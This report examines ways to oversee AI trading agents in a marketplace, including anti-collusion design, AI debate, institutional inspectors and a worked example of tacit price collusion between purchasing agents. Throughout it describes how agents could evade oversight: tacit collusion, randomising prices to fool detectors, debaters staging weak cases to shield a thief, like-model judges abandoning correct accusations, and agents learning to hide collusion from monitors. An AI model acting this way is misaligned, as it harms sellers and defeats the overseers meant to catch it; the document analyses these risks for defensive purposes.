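Market design is different because it can prevent collusion without detecting it. One method is to make buyers submit sealed bids, so that members of a cartel cannot immediately see who has broken the agreement. Another is to restrict announcements, as when the European Commission got container shipping companies to stop publishing their future price intentions, which had let them signal planned increases to one another. New competitors can also disrupt collusion. In France, three mobile phone operators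 avoided selling cheap plans until a fourth entered the market in 2012. The three then launched low-cost brands of their own.

These measures also have drawbacks. Agents that cannot send one another free-form messages will find it harder to fix prices, but also harder to arrange a shared delivery. If the restrictions also cover messages to the market's staff, an agent may be unable to report a cartel it has discovered.

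Governance covers the people and procedures around the market. Idowu and colleagues advise against letting the team that trains agents for performance also decide what counts as collusion. They also suggest changing the models used for oversight from time to time, much as regulators rotate staff so that nobody becomes too close to one company.

They name four difficulties that make AI collusion harder to deal with than the human kind:

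- **Attribution.** Investigators may be unable to tell which agent, or which part of its training, caused the collusion. Two agents may have learned to cooperate without either one proposing it.
- **Identity fluidity.** An owner can release a penalised agent again under a new name.
- **The boundary problem.** Useful cooperation can look like harmful collusion, and in a new kind of market nobody may know what normal competition looks like.
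- **Adversarial adaptation.** Agents that learn how a detector works can add random changes to their prices or take turns winning contracts.

All four also affect an AI immune system. Even with a register of identities, ALIGN's monitors would have to decide whether two agents with similar prices were conspiring. Idowu and colleagues did not test their AI versions of these measures and acknowledge that the measures may interfere with one another.

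### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI. Debate is meant to let a judge who could not solve a problem alone recognise which argument survives the other side's attacks. If a seller in the market were suspected of stealing account details, one debater might point to customers who never received their refunds, and the debater defending the seller would then have to produce the payment records or lose the argument.

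When the winner of a debate gains a point and the loser loses one, each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. A similar incentive could help with agents that stay silent, like those in the Avalon-M1 tests and the Hugging Face attack, which gained nothing by reporting. But mutual monitoring also needs monitors to share evidence, trust one another's warnings and act together, and debaters that cooperated in this way would not give the judge a real contest.

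Two debaters cannot both gain points by colluding, because one's gain is the other's loss. But they might both care about something other than points. Suppose they are copies of the thief's model and want the thief to stay in the market. The one arguing for the prosecution could present a weak case and accept the loss. If the two took turns losing in other cases, each would average zero points, as it would in honest debates between equals. Extra judges would not help much, because they would all hear the same weak case.

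Debaters may also stop competing without meaning to deceive anyone. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both sides. They required each debater to keep to arguments that fitted its assigned position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same answer.

Their judges chose between two statements about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. In consultancy, where a single AI argued for one answer and the judge questioned it, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after). *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier experiments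 in which judges also did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

The improvement is encouraging, but guessing would be right 50% of the time, and 57.6% is far too low to decide whether a trader should lose its business. When the researchers combined people's judgments by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues say the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

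AI judges had mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could have been due to chance. The AI judges started with much higher accuracy than the human judges, so they had less room to improve. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve a group's accuracy.

When AI judges of the same kind discussed a case, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority switched to the right one. The pattern reversed in groups that mixed different kinds of judge. Similar monitors that consult one another before voting might therefore persuade a member to drop a correct accusation.

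Developers can also use debate to train models. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kenton and colleagues in which debate training reduced reward hacking, where a model earns rewards in ways its designers did not intend. In a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, debate training raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

A debate takes too long to stop an infection that doubles every two seconds. Debate would be more useful after containment, for example when an isolated seller appeals. One AI could argue for keeping the seller out, another could argue for letting it back in, and a member of the market's staff could judge.

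### Oversight by people and institutions

How much control people have depends on who owns the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: a single company runs every agent, several organisations share a platform with agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The wholesale market is a shared platform. Each owner can limit its own agent but cannot inspect anyone else's, so the market needs common rules and a requirement that owners share information.

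One of the report's examples shows how one company's ordinary mistake can involve another company. A buyer authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller has done nothing wrong, and the buyer cannot cancel the deal alone.

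An immune system might detect nothing abnormal here. Reid and colleagues suggest simpler controls, such as making the agent confirm before it commits to the final deal, requiring a person to approve large purchases, and adding a clearance period in which the owner can cancel. These controls offer another answer to Yamakawa's worry that people are too slow to watch AI agents, because a market can slow down the few transactions that matter most until people can keep up. The delay would matter little to a company buying a rack of servers, but it could be expensive for a restaurant buying fresh fish.

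Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare measures like these to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer in a different way from driving lessons. They suggest linking agents to people who can be held responsible for them, certifying what agents may do, and creating ways to report incidents and undo harmful actions. An agent's identity number is useful only if others recognise it, but a single company can benefit from a tool for stopping or reversing its agents' actions even if nobody else has one. That makes such tools much easier to introduce than a worldwide network of monitors.

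Outsiders can also work inside the organisation they are checking. On some construction projects, independent monitors attend the meetings where officials evaluate bids, to prevent side deals. Idowu and colleagues propose that outsiders also review groups of AI agents periodically. An inspector based at the market could read its logs, see how staff had set the monitors' thresholds and ask why nobody had acted on an alert. It would have helped to ask this at OpenAI, where a tool reportedly raised an alarm weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

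An inspector with no share in the market's sales has less reason to ignore a large seller's fraud than the market's own staff do. But one person cannot read millions of messages, so the inspector would depend on samples and AI tools. If the market could dismiss the inspector or withhold records, the inspector's independence would have little effect. Rotating inspectors would reduce the risk that they gradually adopt the market's point of view.

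### The approaches side by side

| **Approach** | **Who monitors** | **Who sets the standard** | **Information used** | **Speed of response** | **Effect of collusion** | **Evidence** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALIGN proposal** | Networks of AI monitors, and agents that report one another | People at first, then increasingly AI systems | Behaviour logs, messages, resource use and code history | Target of 15–30 seconds | Monitors can protect a thief or isolate honest agents | One public competition for detectors |
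| **Governed markets** | Automated systems and independent human overseers | Market operators and regulators | Transactions, identities and patterns of contact | Immediate for circuit breakers, slower for investigations | Agents can manipulate reputations, though deposits make this costly | Design only |
| **Institutional AI** | An outside program in the tested version, other agents in the original idea | Whoever writes the public rules | Public market results in the tested version | Automatic once results are available | Penalties discourage it among traders, but colluding supervisors could disable the system | Simulated markets with two firms |
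| **Anti-collusion measures** | Auditors, AI overseers and informers | Competition rules | Prices, bids, messages and confessions | Preventive for market design, slow for audits | Hidden signals and false reports weaken detection | Experience with human cartels and simulations of some measures |
| **Debate** | An opposing AI and a judge | Whoever chooses the question and the judge | Arguments and the evidence debaters present | Too slow for emergencies with a human judge | The judge hears a staged contest | Experiments with mixed results |
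| **People and institutions** | Owners, market staff and outside inspectors | Laws, contracts and platform rules | Logs, audits and incident reports | Hours or longer, unless transactions wait for approval | Owners may profit and look away | Long use among people, little testing with AI agents |

ALIGN stands out in this table for its promised speed and for how much standard-setting it would eventually give to AI systems. The others, at least in their current form, leave most of the rules to people. An operator could adopt ALIGN's speed without giving standard-setting to AI systems, for example by using its edge sensors to trigger a circuit breaker while people write the rules and decide the cases.

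### Two buyers and one price

Suppose two hardware chains buy all the hammers in the wholesale market from 40 small toolmakers. The toolmakers offer 100 crates a day, and each crate is worth $110 to either chain. Each chain's purchasing agent offers $80 a crate and buys 50 crates, so each chain gains $1,500 a day. If one agent offers $81, the other sees the offer and matches it, and each chain's gain falls to $1,450. After a few attempts, both agents stop raising their offers.

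The simulated agents colluded without discussing it and without either owner asking them to, which economists call tacit collusion. It also happens in real markets. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% in areas with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing software, although the programs had no direct way to communicate.

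ALIGN's edge sensors would probably miss the arrangement. The agents' messages are polite, their offers are steady and they pay on time. The toolmakers may not know they could be earning more, so they have no reason to complain. The two buyers are best placed to notice the pattern, but reporting it would cost their owners money. Even if a monitor detected it, isolating both buyers within 30 seconds would leave the toolmakers with nobody to sell to.

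A circuit breaker would not help either, since nothing has changed suddenly. The governed market's search for offers that move together has a better chance, as does the governance graph, which reduced similar behaviour between two sellers. Both need an estimate of what the price would be if the chains were competing, because a price of $80 might be a sign of collusion or might mean that hammers have become less popular.

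Sealed bids would let one agent offer $81 without the other seeing it, buy all 100 crates and gain $2,900 that day. The other agent would notice that it had bought nothing and could respond the next day, so the market might also need to delay the results or attract a third chain. Leniency would be less useful, because agents that never made an agreement may have nothing to confess. But if the agents had fixed the price in messages, one owner would have a good reason to hand over the messages before the other did.

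Asking the chains to approve each purchase would achieve little, since every crate looks like a bargain to the person approving it. The market would have to make owners share their agents' records, including the written reasoning where an agent might explain why it stopped raising its offers. Reid and colleagues warn developers against training agents to avoid triggering such monitoring, because the agents may learn to collude in less visible ways. A monitor with a veto over purchases, as in peer k-oversight, could stop the trade, but only if it recognised that $80 was unfair.

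Debate could help an investigator once the price looked suspicious. One AI would argue that the chains were colluding, and another would look for an innocent explanation, such as falling demand. The two purchasing agents should not take these roles, because both would benefit from the same verdict.

The investigator would also have to consider the boundary problem. Two small shops that openly pooled their orders would pay the same price too, and the toolmakers might welcome the larger orders. Prices alone would not distinguish this from a cartel, so the investigator would need to know what the buyers had agreed and how it affected the toolmakers.

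In this case, the market would do best to start with sealed bids, check prices for suspicious patterns and have a person investigate before anyone pays a fine. An immune system would add little here, but it would be much more useful against a seller stealing account details, because the harm spreads in seconds and an investigation the next morning would come too late.
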